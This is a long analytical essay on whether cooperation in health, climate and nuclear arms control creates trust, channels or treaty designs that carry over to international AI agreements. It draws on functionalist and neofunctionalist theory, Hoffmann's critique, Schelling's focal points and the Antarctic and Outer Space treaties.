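# Does international cooperation in other fields build trust and precedent for AI agreements?

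## The claim and the agreements it concerns

Governments have negotiated over nuclear weapons since the 1940s, the ozone layer since the 1980s and the climate since about 1990. Artificial intelligence came onto the diplomatic agenda much later, and Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit only in November 2023. Some of the people who work on the older subjects hold that a pandemic treaty or a nuclear dialogue, besides serving its own purpose, makes a later agreement on AI easier to reach. Political scientists call the effect of cooperation in one field on cooperation in another "spillover", which is positive if it makes the second kind of cooperation more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. The claim is that the spillover from health, climate and arms control to AI is positive, and usually also that it is large enough to count as a reason for doing the work.

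### Who makes the claim

Thomas Greminger, a Swiss diplomat who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), made a version of the claim to general readers in August 2026. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, he writes that history offers "plenty of precedent" for states with different world views tackling a common threat, and he lists the thinning of the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation. He adds two recent agreements, a UN convention against cybercrime and a treaty on ocean conservation. In diplomacy, a precedent is an earlier agreement that does not legally bind negotiators but that they can point to as a model or as proof that agreement is possible. Greminger mostly uses the word in the second sense.

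He writes that a shared perception of threat "may be sufficient" to get rivals to negotiate. He does not claim that the ozone treaty taught Washington and Beijing to trust each other. If he is right, the treaty is an example of how rivals come to agree, and it need not be a cause of any later agreement. Two governments that feared AI enough could reach an agreement on it even if the ozone treaty had never existed.

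*Kindling trust, reducing risk*, a May 2024 editorial in The Christian Science Monitor, goes further. American and Chinese envoys had just met in Geneva to discuss the security risks of AI, a week after the two countries' new climate envoys held their first meeting in Washington. The editorial presents these meetings as examples of how recognizing mutual threats can move rivals to "dissolve suspicion and build trust". On this view, talks produce trust, and trust from one set of talks could presumably carry over to another.

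As US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan suggested that a new arms control effort could begin with the major nuclear powers notifying each other of ballistic missile test launches, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. This fairly basic pact could, by the newspaper's account, lead to others on crisis communication and on restricting the use of AI. This is the most concrete form of the claim because it specifies which agreement would come first and which could follow.

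A much looser version of the claim is about cooperation in general. When negotiators finished the draft pandemic agreement in April 2025, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), said it showed that multilateralism was "alive and well", according to UN Geneva's *Countries finalize historic pandemic agreement after three years* (2025). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has likewise cited the pandemic, ocean and development-finance deals as "signs of momentum". But Chatham House's *The Pandemic Agreement may weaken, rather than strengthen multilateralism* (2025) warns that the effort may end up as a cautionary tale about self-interest, rivalry and fatigue after a crisis. A disappointing agreement also sets a precedent, which opponents of an AI treaty can cite as easily as supporters can.

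### What is supposed to carry over

These writers are talking about different things. At least three things could carry over from one field of cooperation to another, and evidence that one does is not evidence that the others do.

One claim is that cooperation in other fields builds trust between governments. In treaties, trust means how likely one state thinks another is to keep an agreement even when it could gain by cheating. For example, if China notified the United States of every missile test for ten years, American officials might trust a Chinese promise about AI more.

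Channels, institutions and experienced people are a separate matter. A channel is a standing means of contact between governments, such as a hotline, a regular meeting or a notification centre. A military hotline set up for missile crises could also carry a warning about a malfunctioning AI system. People also move between negotiations. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, has returned to the leadership of the pandemic negotiations. Reusing expertise within a single field is easy, but it is far less obvious that an expert on pathogen sharing would be much use in a negotiation about AI models.

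Then there is treaty design, meaning the working parts of an agreement: inspections, thresholds, expert panels, funding, exit clauses. An AI agreement could, for instance, copy the way climate scientists assess the evidence for governments. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, go through four such models:

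- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines inspections with technical assistance, which they offer as a guide to making AI commitments credible.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews the science in repeated rounds, which suits a field with a lot of uncertainty.
- The World Trade Organization settles disputes between its members under binding rules.
- WHO's health regulations oblige states to report epidemics.

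Lists like this are common, but Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that people who propose such analogies have seldom examined in detail whether the analogies fit.

The distinction between designs, channels and trust matters because they carry over to other agreements under different conditions. Anyone can copy a design without goodwill, and a government can borrow a clause from a treaty it never joined. A channel works only for the governments it connects. Trust is narrower still, because it is one particular government's confidence in another. American officials learn nothing about China when Brazil and Norway gain confidence in each other at a climate conference.

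### The agreements in other fields

Nearly every state has joined the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which was adopted in 1992. It commits them to the general aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate, to reporting their emissions and to meeting regularly, but it sets no binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets for industrialised countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party chooses its own target, reports on its progress and submits a new target every five years. Parties are legally required to do these things but not to meet their targets.

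People in AI policy mostly want to borrow the climate field's apparatus around these treaties. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge, which in the climate case includes the IPCC, the Green Climate Fund, UN agencies, development banks and coalitions of cities. The idea of borrowing from it predates the current excitement about chatbots. *Cooperation in a bipolar world* (Burrows and Mueller-Kaler, 2021) describes roundtables at which French leaders pointed to the UN climate process as a lesson for AI. They hoped that consultations among experts might establish an agreed baseline of harms and benefits as a common starting point for governments.

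The WHO Pandemic Agreement is the newest and least finished of these agreements. WHO's member states adopted it as a legally binding instrument on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of negotiations. They left the hardest issue, "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", for an annex. Countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. The American broadcaster GPB reports that one goal is for companies to donate 20% of their pandemic products or make that share more affordable.

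The annex still does not exist. In November 2026 governments promised to have it ready for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes some of the questions still open two months earlier: which pathogens count as having "pandemic potential", what a country must do when it detects one, which laboratories and databases take part, and to whom the advisory group reports. Delegates described the mood as calm and saw their positions converging, though they reached no consensus. States cannot sign the main agreement while talks on the annex continue, as the *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) explains, so anyone who cites the Pandemic Agreement as a precedent for AI is citing a text that no government has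 yet been able to sign. Once signed, it will still need 60 ratifications. It has no enforcement mechanism, and the United States, which helped to draft it, is outside.

Nuclear diplomacy has the longest record. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed to their first limits on strategic weapons in 1972. A 1987 treaty abolished a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. Later treaties cut the long-range arsenals. The last of these, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and expired in February 2026. The two governments were openly hostile for much of this period.

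Kimball (2023) notes that the United States held arms control talks with the Soviet Union and Russia for decades but has had no sustained dialogue with China. The United States and China did hold arms control talks in November 2023, and in *China–US talks offer optimism at bleak time for arms control* (2023), Chatham House hoped that these might eventually lead to nuclear reductions or agreements on space security. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi reached a non-binding agreement that the use of nuclear weapons should remain under human control. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026), reporting on discussions about nuclear cooperation between the two countries, calls their earlier collaboration on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes a foundation for future efforts.

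The United States and China are the two leading powers in AI, but they lack the rich history of nuclear agreements that the United States has with Russia. Russia has agreements with both countries on notifying missile launches, but at the time of Sullivan's proposal the United States and China had none with each other. Asia Times has since named such an arrangement as the most obvious place for the two to start. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) describes a dispute rather than cooperation: the United States has accused China of secret nuclear tests, China denies it, and the organisation that monitors the test ban treaty could not substantiate the charge.

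### What an AI agreement could be

"AI agreement" covers everything from a paragraph in a communiqué to an inspection regime. The least demanding kind is a shared statement, such as the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 summit or the Biden–Xi sentence on nuclear weapons, which concerns AI as much as warheads. A regular exchange between government experts is a little more demanding. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting there, with no bargaining, and leaving red lines and limits on releasing models until confidence has grown. An incident hotline might come next. AI Safety in China summarises the views of a Tsinghua University scholar who wants a communication mechanism for AI incidents and warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. The most demanding kind would limit the development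 of the most powerful systems, with verification, meaning a way for each party to check that the others comply. Three of OpenAI's founders called in 2023 for an "IAEA" for superintelligence, but no government is bound by such verified limits today. The Carnegie Endowment paper expected non-binding agreements to come first, and so far they mostly have.

The main exception is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the European Union.) In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the treaty, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).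 The treaty is not yet in force either, because that requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state.

Other schemes are still proposals. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out its four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Greminger supports a "Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk", a light framework of common definitions, minimum safeguards and collective responses. The United Nations has set up a scientific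 panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on its governance, which provide assessment and discussion but impose no limits.

What an AI agreement would gain from cooperation in other fields depends a good deal on which of these kinds of agreement it is. A joint statement requires hardly any trust or design, while verified limits would require a lot of design and enough trust to cover whatever the inspectors could not see.

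### The question in a form that evidence can answer

The fact that one agreement came before another does not show that the first helped produce the second. The climate and AI meetings that impressed The Christian Science Monitor took place about a week apart. The climate talks may have helped the AI talks, but the timing could also mean that the two governments were willing to discuss both subjects anyway.

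Testing the claim means asking whether an AI agreement would be less likely, later or weaker (with fewer parties, vaguer duties or no verification) if the other cooperation had not taken place. Nobody can observe that alternative history, but there is evidence to look for. If trust carries over, a government should accept a promise on AI that it would once have refused, and do so because of how the other side behaved in other fields. If channels carry over, governments should handle AI matters through bodies and hotlines they created for other purposes, in cases where they had no time to build new ones. If a design is borrowed, the agreement's text should show it, but it is harder to establish whether the negotiators would have been stuck without it.

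## The view that cooperation in one field spreads to others

The idea that governments can begin with easy agreements and work up to hard ones is older than any treaty described so far. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political thinker working in Britain, gave it its classic form in *A Working Peace System*, a 1943 pamphlet. *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (Rosenboim, 2013) recounts how the war prompted many people to outline a new world order. Mitrany's outline, called functionalism, starts from practical tasks rather than a constitution. Governments would hand each task, such as controlling a disease or managing a waterway, to a specialised international body run by experts, and the task would determine the body's structure and powers. As these bodies multiplied and ordinary people came to depend on them, governments would get into the habit of working together and would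 lose more by breaking with the others.

Today's argument that cooperation on pandemics makes AI agreements easier to reach is very close to Mitrany's theory. Mitrany also did not limit his theory to one region, so it fits global treaties better than most later theories do.

The obvious objection to Mitrany is that he leaves out politics. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, a French reassessment of his work, argues that he puts too much faith in common needs and ends up implying that experts can settle political conflicts by debating them. Epidemiologists from rival countries may well agree on how a virus spreads, but their governments may still disagree about who gets the vaccine first. Political disputes of this kind are the main reason the annex to the Pandemic Agreement has been held up.

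### How one sector leads to the next

Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, revised the theory to account for politics. In *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas (1958) studied the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries had placed two industries under a common authority. His theory, neofunctionalism, holds that integration in one sector creates pressure to integrate others. He used "integration" to mean that political actors shift their loyalties, expectations and activities to a new centre, which has or demands jurisdiction over the existing states. This goes further than cooperation, and very few people want it from a climate treaty.

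Haas assumed that governments, companies and officials all pursue their own interests, and that those interests change as people learn what they gain from cooperation. A large part of the theory's appeal for AI is that it does not rely on goodwill between Washington and Beijing, since a theory that did would be of little use.

The best-known part of the mechanism is functional spillover, in which one sector can't work properly under common rules until a neighbouring sector comes under them too. Suppose six countries abolish their tariffs on coal and steel. A French steelworks can now buy German coal without paying duty. But if the railways charge more for freight that has crossed a border, the extra charge replaces much of the old tariff. The governments then have to deal with transport as well, or give up part of what they wanted from the coal and steel agreement. Common transport rules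 then affect other industries, and so on. Haas thought this process would eventually extend to the entire economy.

The free movement of people in the European Community is a later and stronger example than coal. To let people move freely within the single market, each state had to consider giving up the checks at its internal borders. It would then depend on its neighbours' checks at the external borders, which led governments to a common visa policy. Asylum came next, because a person refused in one country could otherwise travel to another and apply again. In *Neofunctionalism*, Niemann and Schmitter treat this as a case of strong functional pressure, but they add that such pressure works only through people who find it convincing. Europe's borders had always been porous, and abolishing the checks arguably changed less than governments supposed. Governments acted because nearly everyone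 involved accepted that removing internal checks called for common policies on visas and asylum.

In political spillover, companies, trade unions and parties discover that decisions they care about are now made at the European level, so they organise there, and if they benefit from the arrangement they ask for more of it. Haas concentrated on these private groups. Leon Lindberg, the other leading neofunctionalist, paid more attention to civil servants. The Community's working groups brought thousands of national officials into regular contact, and Lindberg expected that they would gradually stop treating every meeting as a contest between national positions and start solving problems together. This part of the theory comes closest to the everyday claim that negotiations build trust.

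In this view, a central institution also helps cooperation spread, which later writers called cultivated spillover. The Coal and Steel Community had a High Authority, and its successor had the European Commission. Both had staff with an interest in enlarging their own responsibilities. They could also assemble package deals across related subjects, which governments bargaining alone find difficult. Each government gave something up and got something else. Haas called the result "upgrading the common interest", as opposed to settling for whatever the least willing government would accept.

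Spillover should speed up as more policy areas come under common rules. With *n* areas there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might affect each other, so 4 areas make 6 pairs and 8 areas make 28. This growth is quadratic, though Niemann and Schmitter, who take the point from the political scientist Paul Pierson, call it exponential. Two areas that could affect each other often don't, but the growing number of pairs is still a reason to expect more spillover within an organisation that covers many policy areas, like the European Union, than between a handful of separate treaties.

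### What happened in Europe

Jean Monnet, the French planner behind the Coal and Steel Community, wanted above all to prevent another war between France and Germany. He chose coal and steel because any such war would need them. Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005) note in *Transformations in World Politics* that both industries were also in decline, so governments had a reason to share the costs of adjustment. The Community began work in 1952, seven years after the Second World War ended. It is a strong example of bitter enemies starting with practical cooperation, although Monnet also had the support of the United States, on which all six governments depended.

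The same six governments tried almost immediately to extend the method to defence. In May 1952 they signed a treaty for a European Defence Community with a common army, but the project ended when the French parliament refused to ratify the treaty in August 1954. According to *E.B・ハースの統合論*, a Japanese study of Haas's theory, the Japanese political scientist Takehiko Kamo later used this sequence to argue that spillover is not automatic. He held that a welfare agreement does not easily displace the politics of defence and strategy, and that there may even be a gap between the two that governments cannot cross.

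The six went back to economics. In 1957 they signed the treaties that created the European Economic Community, which was to be a customs union and then a common market, and Euratom, a community for atomic energy. Monnet had expected atomic energy to lead integration because it was new and expensive and had few established firms to object to common control. The customs union led instead. The six completed it ahead of schedule and made progress on a common agricultural policy, while Euratom remained minor because governments preferred to run their own nuclear programmes and France was working on a bomb.

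AI has more in common with atomic energy in 1957 than with tariffs because it is a new technology with military uses and governments see it as a source of national power. Monnet's reasons for optimism about atomic cooperation would apply rather well to AI, but Euratom achieved less than he hoped, so there is reason to be careful with them.

Niemann and Schmitter write that cooperation under the Coal and Steel Community had "spilled over" into the two new Communities, and the timing fits. The timing would also fit a simpler explanation, that six governments wanted closer economic ties throughout the 1950s and signed one treaty after another to get them. The failure of the Defence Community may even have helped the two new Communities, by leaving economic cooperation as the only option. The first Community clearly did provide a working example of a common executive, and people who knew how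 to run one. The Defence Community is a better test of whether cooperation spreads, because the members and the period were the same and only the subject changed.

### Hoffmann and the heart of the artichoke

In 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, withdrew his representatives from the Economic Community's Council of Ministers and effectively paralysed it. He objected to the growing powers of the Commission and to the planned move to majority voting, which would have allowed the others to overrule France. Haas had seen the first Community as the start of a more or less automatic process, and had predicted a European political community before the end of the twelve-year transition set by the 1957 treaty. The crisis made that outcome look very unlikely.

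Hoffmann (1966), in *Obstinate or Obsolete?*, argued that the obstacles to European integration went deeper than de Gaulle. He distinguished welfare, where Monnet's method worked relatively well, from "high politics", meaning foreign policy, security and the use of force. In welfare, a government can accept a loss on fish this year because it expects a gain on grain next year. It won't make that trade on a vital matter, because no gains elsewhere would make up for losing control of its own defence. Vagueness makes an economic scheme attractive to everyone, because each party can hope that the final version will suit it, but it makes a security scheme frightening, because the final version might not.

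Monnet's supporters hoped to remove national sovereignty piece by piece, like the leaves of an artichoke. Hoffmann replied that an artichoke has a heart, and that governments would become more watchful as others got closer to it. If he is right, successful cooperation on easy subjects could make governments more guarded about hard ones, which would be worse for the spillover view than no effect. He also thought conflict over security could spread to welfare talks that had been going well.

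A less famous part of his essay bears even more directly on AI. Hoffmann observed that common institutions suit small states, which have little high politics to protect and do badly in ordinary bargaining with large ones. Large states have more to lose from such institutions and less to gain. He compared the Commission's officials, facing the bigger powers, to Jonahs trying to turn whales into jellyfish. The two countries that matter most for AI are the largest powers, so his argument applies to them most strongly.

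Haas's side had answers. He denied that the line between welfare and high politics was so clear, and he predicted that Europe would get across it, according to Ruggie and three co-authors (2008), in their introduction to a reissue of *Beyond the Nation-State*. Later neofunctionalists pointed out that de Gaulle delayed the Community without stopping it. The single market programme of the 1980s revived integration, and after German reunification the members agreed in 1991 to create a common currency, an idea that governments had rejected several times as too great an intrusion on sovereignty. Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues offer this as proof that Haas's process can reach the concerns of high politics. Germany's neighbours worried about its power, and they dealt with the worry by binding Germany more tightly into common institutions. (These defenders are hardly neutral. Philippe Schmitter,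 a co-author of all three of the accounts of Haas used here, began as his research assistant and still counts himself a neofunctionalist. They do report Haas's failures candidly, though.)

The reply answers a strict reading of Hoffmann, since a currency is a serious thing to give up, but it gives little support for extending the argument to AI. By 1991 the members had spent almost forty years under common institutions with a court and an executive, and the defenders themselves say that the process deals with such problems only once it has reached a certain level. Even then, governments gave up their currencies but kept their own armies. The United States and China have no common institution like the Community of 1991, and both would see limits on advanced AI as closer to defence than to currency.

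### Haas changes his mind

Haas took the criticism more seriously than many of his followers did. In two works of the 1970s he called neofunctionalism obsolescent. This largely ended interest in the theory for a decade, because few scholars wanted to defend it after its founder had given it up. De Gaulle was the immediate reason, but Haas went on to study a broader problem. In *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration*, Haas (1976) described governments as facing "turbulence", in which many problems affect one another and piecemeal solutions no longer work. They were responding with what he called fragmented issue linkage, connecting particular problems as the need arose. This approach competed with the older habit of proceeding by small steps, and he did not expect it to produce any final set of regional institutions.

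Haas still believed that problems in different fields were connected, but he no longer believed that the connections push governments in one direction. Linking health to trade in a negotiation may produce a bigger agreement or a deadlock on both.

When integration picked up again in the mid-1980s, Haas turned out to have been wrong about being wrong, a phrase that Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues borrow from Emanuel Adler. However, they don't claim that the revival simply vindicated him. Neofunctionalism worked best while discreet officials and lobbyists made the decisions and voters paid little attention. Once parties began to win and lose votes over Europe, it became much harder to work that way. Ordinary voters already have opinions about AI, and since 2020 they have had opinions about pandemics too.

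Schmitter kept the theory and dropped the idea that spillover is automatic. In his version, tension between what an organisation has to do and what it is able to do forces its members to respond in some way, and extending cooperation to a new field is only one of the possible responses. He names several others:

- **Spill-around:** governments set up more specialised bodies, each under their own control, without strengthening the centre.
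- **Build-up:** they give the existing organisation more authority but no new subjects.
- **Muddle-about:** they try to keep cooperating without changing the institutions.
- **Spillback:** they withdraw from commitments that they have already made.

An organisation can also settle into doing its own job indefinitely without affecting anything else, which Schmitter calls "encapsulation".

The early theory predicted that cooperation would spread. Schmitter's version allows for it to spread, stay the same or shrink, which makes the theory more believable but weaker support for anyone who wants to promise results. Using it means finding out which conditions lead to which outcome. AI diplomacy so far, with its summits, its UN panel and dialogue, and a separate Council of Europe convention, looks a lot like spill-around.

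### Tests outside Europe

Even if cooperation had always spread from one field to others in Europe, it might not do so among countries with less in common. In *International Integration* (1961), Haas asked whether techniques developed in Luxembourg and Brussels could work in Accra, Bangkok or Cairo, or at the UN in New York. He was sceptical. He concluded that if other regions integrated, they would do so for their own reasons, and that Europe's experience had not revealed a universal law.

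His main test was *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), a study of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets standards on matters such as working hours and the right to join a union. He wanted to know whether the practical work of such bodies was leading towards a world system that would supersede the nation-state. The ILO was a favourable case. It had existed since 1919, long enough for slow effects to appear, and it dealt with labour and welfare, the subjects closest to the forces that had driven integration in Europe. It also gives seats to trade unions and employers alongside governments, so the organised interests that the theory relies on already took part in its work.

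Haas coded more than forty years of ILO conventions and examined how far the members agreed on the organisation's purpose and how independent its secretariat was. He found that the ILO had built up a meaningful body of labour law and that a network of unions and other groups had formed around its work, but he found few of the consequences his theory predicted. Workers, employers and governments had no common set of ideas or interests, so they could agree only on neutral technical services, and the secretariat could rarely lead them further. According to the 2008 introduction, the organisation could not transcend the politics of its national governments.

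Haas's study of the ILO covers only one organisation, which is a small sample, because he left Geneva before he could compare it with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. His later research on other bodies supports the same conclusion, though. He saw decay over time in UN peacekeeping. Most of the other areas of cooperation he examined lay between peacekeeping and European integration, and they remained encapsulated, with few if any signs of learning or of a general expansion of cooperation. This is probably the most important finding in the literature for the claim about AI, because health, climate and arms control bodies resemble this middle group far more than they resemble the European Community.

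Sewell (1966), in *Functionalism and World Politics*, applied Mitrany's older theory to the financing of economic development. He studied the World Bank, two of its affiliates (the International Finance Corporation and the International Development Association) and the UN Special Fund. The Bank opened in 1946 and acquired one affiliate in 1956 and the other in 1960. A political struggle over who would control the funds shaped these bodies at least as much as the technical requirements of development did, so although their growth looks like spillover, it gives Mitrany's theory less support than it first appears to. Poorer countries had campaigned through the 1950s for a large UN development fund in which each state would have an equal vote. The United States and other rich countries resisted, and eventually accepted a smaller Special Fund at the UN and a new lending arm at the Bank, where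 votes depend largely on money. All four bodies continued to finance development and did not expand into other fields.

None of these case studies can say how often cooperation spreads in general; statistical studies of treaties address that more directly.

### The conditions, and whether AI meets them

European integration, which Haas studied, had tightly connected sectors, organised interests that wanted more integration, and a strong central body. His argument extends to AI only if similar conditions hold between AI and the field where cooperation began.

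One test of the connection between sectors is whether the first agreement would stop working properly unless governments also agreed on AI. By this test, the connection is weak for climate. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, but countries already report the emissions of the power stations that supply them, and a country could meet its Paris Agreement target without an AI treaty. The connection is stronger for health. If AI tools made it easier to turn the genetic sequences shared under the pandemic annex into a weapon, governments might be unable to run the scheme safely without rules on who may use the data and for what.

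Of the other fields, nuclear arms control is the most closely linked to AI. It depends on governments keeping firm control of their weapons and reading each other's signals correctly, and AI in early-warning or command systems could interfere with both. This is why Sullivan's suggested route from missile notifications to restrictions on AI makes sense. The United States and China had no nuclear arms treaty with each other when Biden and Xi made their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, so the statement doesn't fit the idea of functional spillover, although it resembles a small case of it.

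Even where cooperation in another field does spread to AI, it leads to agreements on the AI issues that affect that field. Pathogen sharing might produce rules on biological data, and arms control might produce rules on AI in nuclear command. Both kinds of cooperation would still work without a general limit on how powerful AI systems may become, so functional spillover gives little reason to expect one.

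Interest groups that would push to extend cooperation from climate and health to AI are harder to find. Niemann and Schmitter conclude that interest groups push for common rules when the gains are high and easy to see, and when the groups have had time to learn how the institution works. The single market met these conditions well. Large European companies could see the advantage of one set of regulations over twelve, and they lobbied for it. The groups that have worked with the climate and health bodies for decades are energy firms, drug companies, environmental organisations and medical charities. Some of them use AI, but few have much to gain from a treaty on it. AI companies might well want one set of rules instead of many, but they would want this for their own business reasons, even if there were no climate convention.

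Scientists are a partial exception. In his later work, Haas put more weight on communities of experts who share an understanding of causes and some political values, and who can change what governments believe is in their interest. The climate field has such a community, and its methods could be useful in AI. But Haas also held that expert agreement has no effect until governments acknowledge it, and the agreement among climatologists does not extend to AI.

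None of the three fields has a central body like the High Authority. No single body directs the climate institutions, and WHO can convene governments and propose texts but can't enforce them. The IAEA's inspectors give it technical authority, but its members granted that authority for nuclear material, and the agency can't extend it to data centres on its own.

The UN Secretary-General's office is the best candidate for producing cultivated spillover because it has no single field to defend. John Ruggie, a former student of Haas, became Kofi Annan's adviser on strategic planning in 1997 and deliberately applied Haas's ideas about upgrading the common interest. One result was the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme to promote principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, which more than 3,500 companies and civil society groups had joined by 2008. An energetic central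 office therefore appears able to extend cooperation to new subjects at the global level, though the Compact's commitments were not binding.

Niemann and Schmitter write that the theory also presumes members with developed, diversified economies and democratic politics, because interest groups have to be free to organise and press their governments. Haas allowed that other systems might have an equivalent, and Chinese companies and ministries do have interests of their own. But they can't form an independent cross-border lobby with American firms the way French and German industrialists could with each other.

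Lindberg expected officials who met often to learn to solve problems together. Niemann and Schmitter find that this learning takes time, suffers when the subject becomes politicised, and works much less well if the others in the group distrust an important member. So Washington and Beijing would need some trust at the start for this process to build more.

Governments can also anticipate spillover and refuse to cooperate because of it. In the 1996–97 negotiations that led to the EU's Amsterdam treaty, several members saw the advantage of letting the Commission negotiate trade in services for all of them. They refused, partly because they feared the Commission would then use this power to regulate services inside their countries. Similarly, if people promote a pandemic or nuclear inspection scheme as a rehearsal for AI inspections, a government that does not want its AI laboratories inspected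 would have a reason to reject a scheme it might otherwise have accepted.

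## The view that channels and treaty designs carry over even when trust does not

Haas's theory relies on people changing as they cooperate. A more modest argument is that earlier agreements can be useful even without that change. Two governments that completely distrust each other can still copy a clause that worked elsewhere, or send a message over a line their predecessors installed for another purpose. If that is right, work on health, climate and arms control could contribute to an AI agreement even if it never improved relations between Washington and Beijing.

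### Why rivals can reuse a tool

Part of the argument comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't arrange it beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Other places and times would have worked as well, but each person expected the other to think of these. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

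In the simplest version, two players each pick one of *n* options, and both win if they pick the same one. Every match is an equilibrium, meaning neither player would gain by switching alone, so the payoffs don't help them choose which match to aim for. Players who pick at random succeed with probability 1/*n*, or one time in ten with ten options. A focal point can raise that probability close to 1 without changing the payoffs or requiring either player to trust the other.

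Unlike the strangers in Schelling's coordination problems, diplomats can talk to each other, but they still have to agree on one text out of many acceptable ones. Suppose there are ten workable definitions of a "large" AI training run, and each side suspects that the other's preferred definition hides an advantage. They can settle on a formula from a treaty both signed years ago, since neither side chose it with AI in mind.

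A focal point doesn't make anyone keep to an agreement, though. In a chapter of AI Safety Fundamentals' compilation *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, the American defence analyst Paul Scharre applies Schelling's idea to poison gas. European armies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Schelling thought the simplicity of "no gas" helped, since "some gas" would have raised questions about where, when and how much. Britain and Germany also tried to avoid bombing each other's civilians, a much vaguer rule, and failed. But Scharre thinks fear of retaliation is what actually restrained governments. Japan used gas against China, which had none to use in return. So a focal point can reduce the trust rivals need to settle on terms, but they still need about as much trust to rely on those terms, unless they can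 retaliate or inspect.

Copying an existing treaty also saves time, because lawyers who start from a tested text don't have to invent definitions, voting rules and exit clauses. An existing agreement is also evidence that a similar one is feasible. Most of the world already admits nuclear inspectors, so it is hard to argue that no state would let foreigners inspect its most sensitive industry.

Existing offices can help in a similar way. A secure line needs equipment, translators, staff on duty at night and rules about who receives a message. Once two governments have paid for these, using the line for another subject costs much less than setting up a new one.

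### From Antarctica to outer space

The Antarctic Treaty is probably the clearest case of a treaty design that carried over to other agreements. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it in December 1959. It created the first demilitarised continent and the first nuclear-weapon-free zone, and it had an unusually thorough inspection system. Musto (2019), in *Antarctic arms control as past precedent*, finds that the United States, which led the negotiations, at first justified these measures as an isolated arrangement, but that various officials involved in the talks soon began to see uses for them elsewhere.

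President Eisenhower was one of them. In September 1960 he proposed to the UN General Assembly that governments apply the treaty's principles to space. According to Time, he argued that countries had not yet developed vested interests there, so "Barriers to agreement are now lower than they will ever be again".

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967. Its drafters modelled its concepts and some of its provisions on the Antarctic Treaty, according to the history of the negotiations in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. The rule for the Moon and other celestial bodies is nearly word for word the same as the one for Antarctica. Both allow only peaceful uses and ban military bases, fortifications, weapons tests and manoeuvres, although soldiers may take part in research. The drafters went further than their model on territory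 by ruling out ownership of the Moon, which nobody owned. The 1959 treaty could only freeze territorial claims, because seven countries already claimed parts of Antarctica.

The Outer Space Treaty has weaker inspection terms than the Antarctic Treaty. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Antarctic Treaty*, Eisenhower presented inspection as the assurance that the continent would stay peaceful, and Antarctic observers may go anywhere at any time. Visitors to a base on the Moon must give reasonable notice and have a right to visit only on a basis of reciprocity. In orbit, where the military interests were, the Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction but provides for no inspections. When the UN first called for that ban in 1963, the United States accepted it because it judged its own tracking systems good enough to detect a violation.

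For three years after Eisenhower's speech, the precedent had little visible effect. Moscow would not limit space to peaceful uses unless the Americans also gave up the foreign bases where they kept shorter-range missiles. It dropped this condition in September 1963, soon after the two countries and Britain had signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The test ban may have led to the change, or both agreements may have resulted from the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis. The State Department's account gives the order of events but doesn't explain why Moscow changed its position. The Antarctic model can't explain it, because it was the same in 1963 as in 1960.

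The Antarctic Treaty may help explain why the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Outer Space Treaty so quickly. Both governments submitted drafts on 16 June 1966, and by September they had agreed on most provisions. But some of the credit belongs to the declaration of principles for space that the General Assembly had adopted in 1963, which was a much closer model.

The copy has lasted, and by 2024 it had 115 parties, including every major spacefaring nation, according to The Planetary Society's *What is the Outer Space Treaty?* No government is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit, though the United States said in 2024 that Russia was developing a satellite to carry one. No one has tested the inspection clause, because the Moon has no bases to visit.

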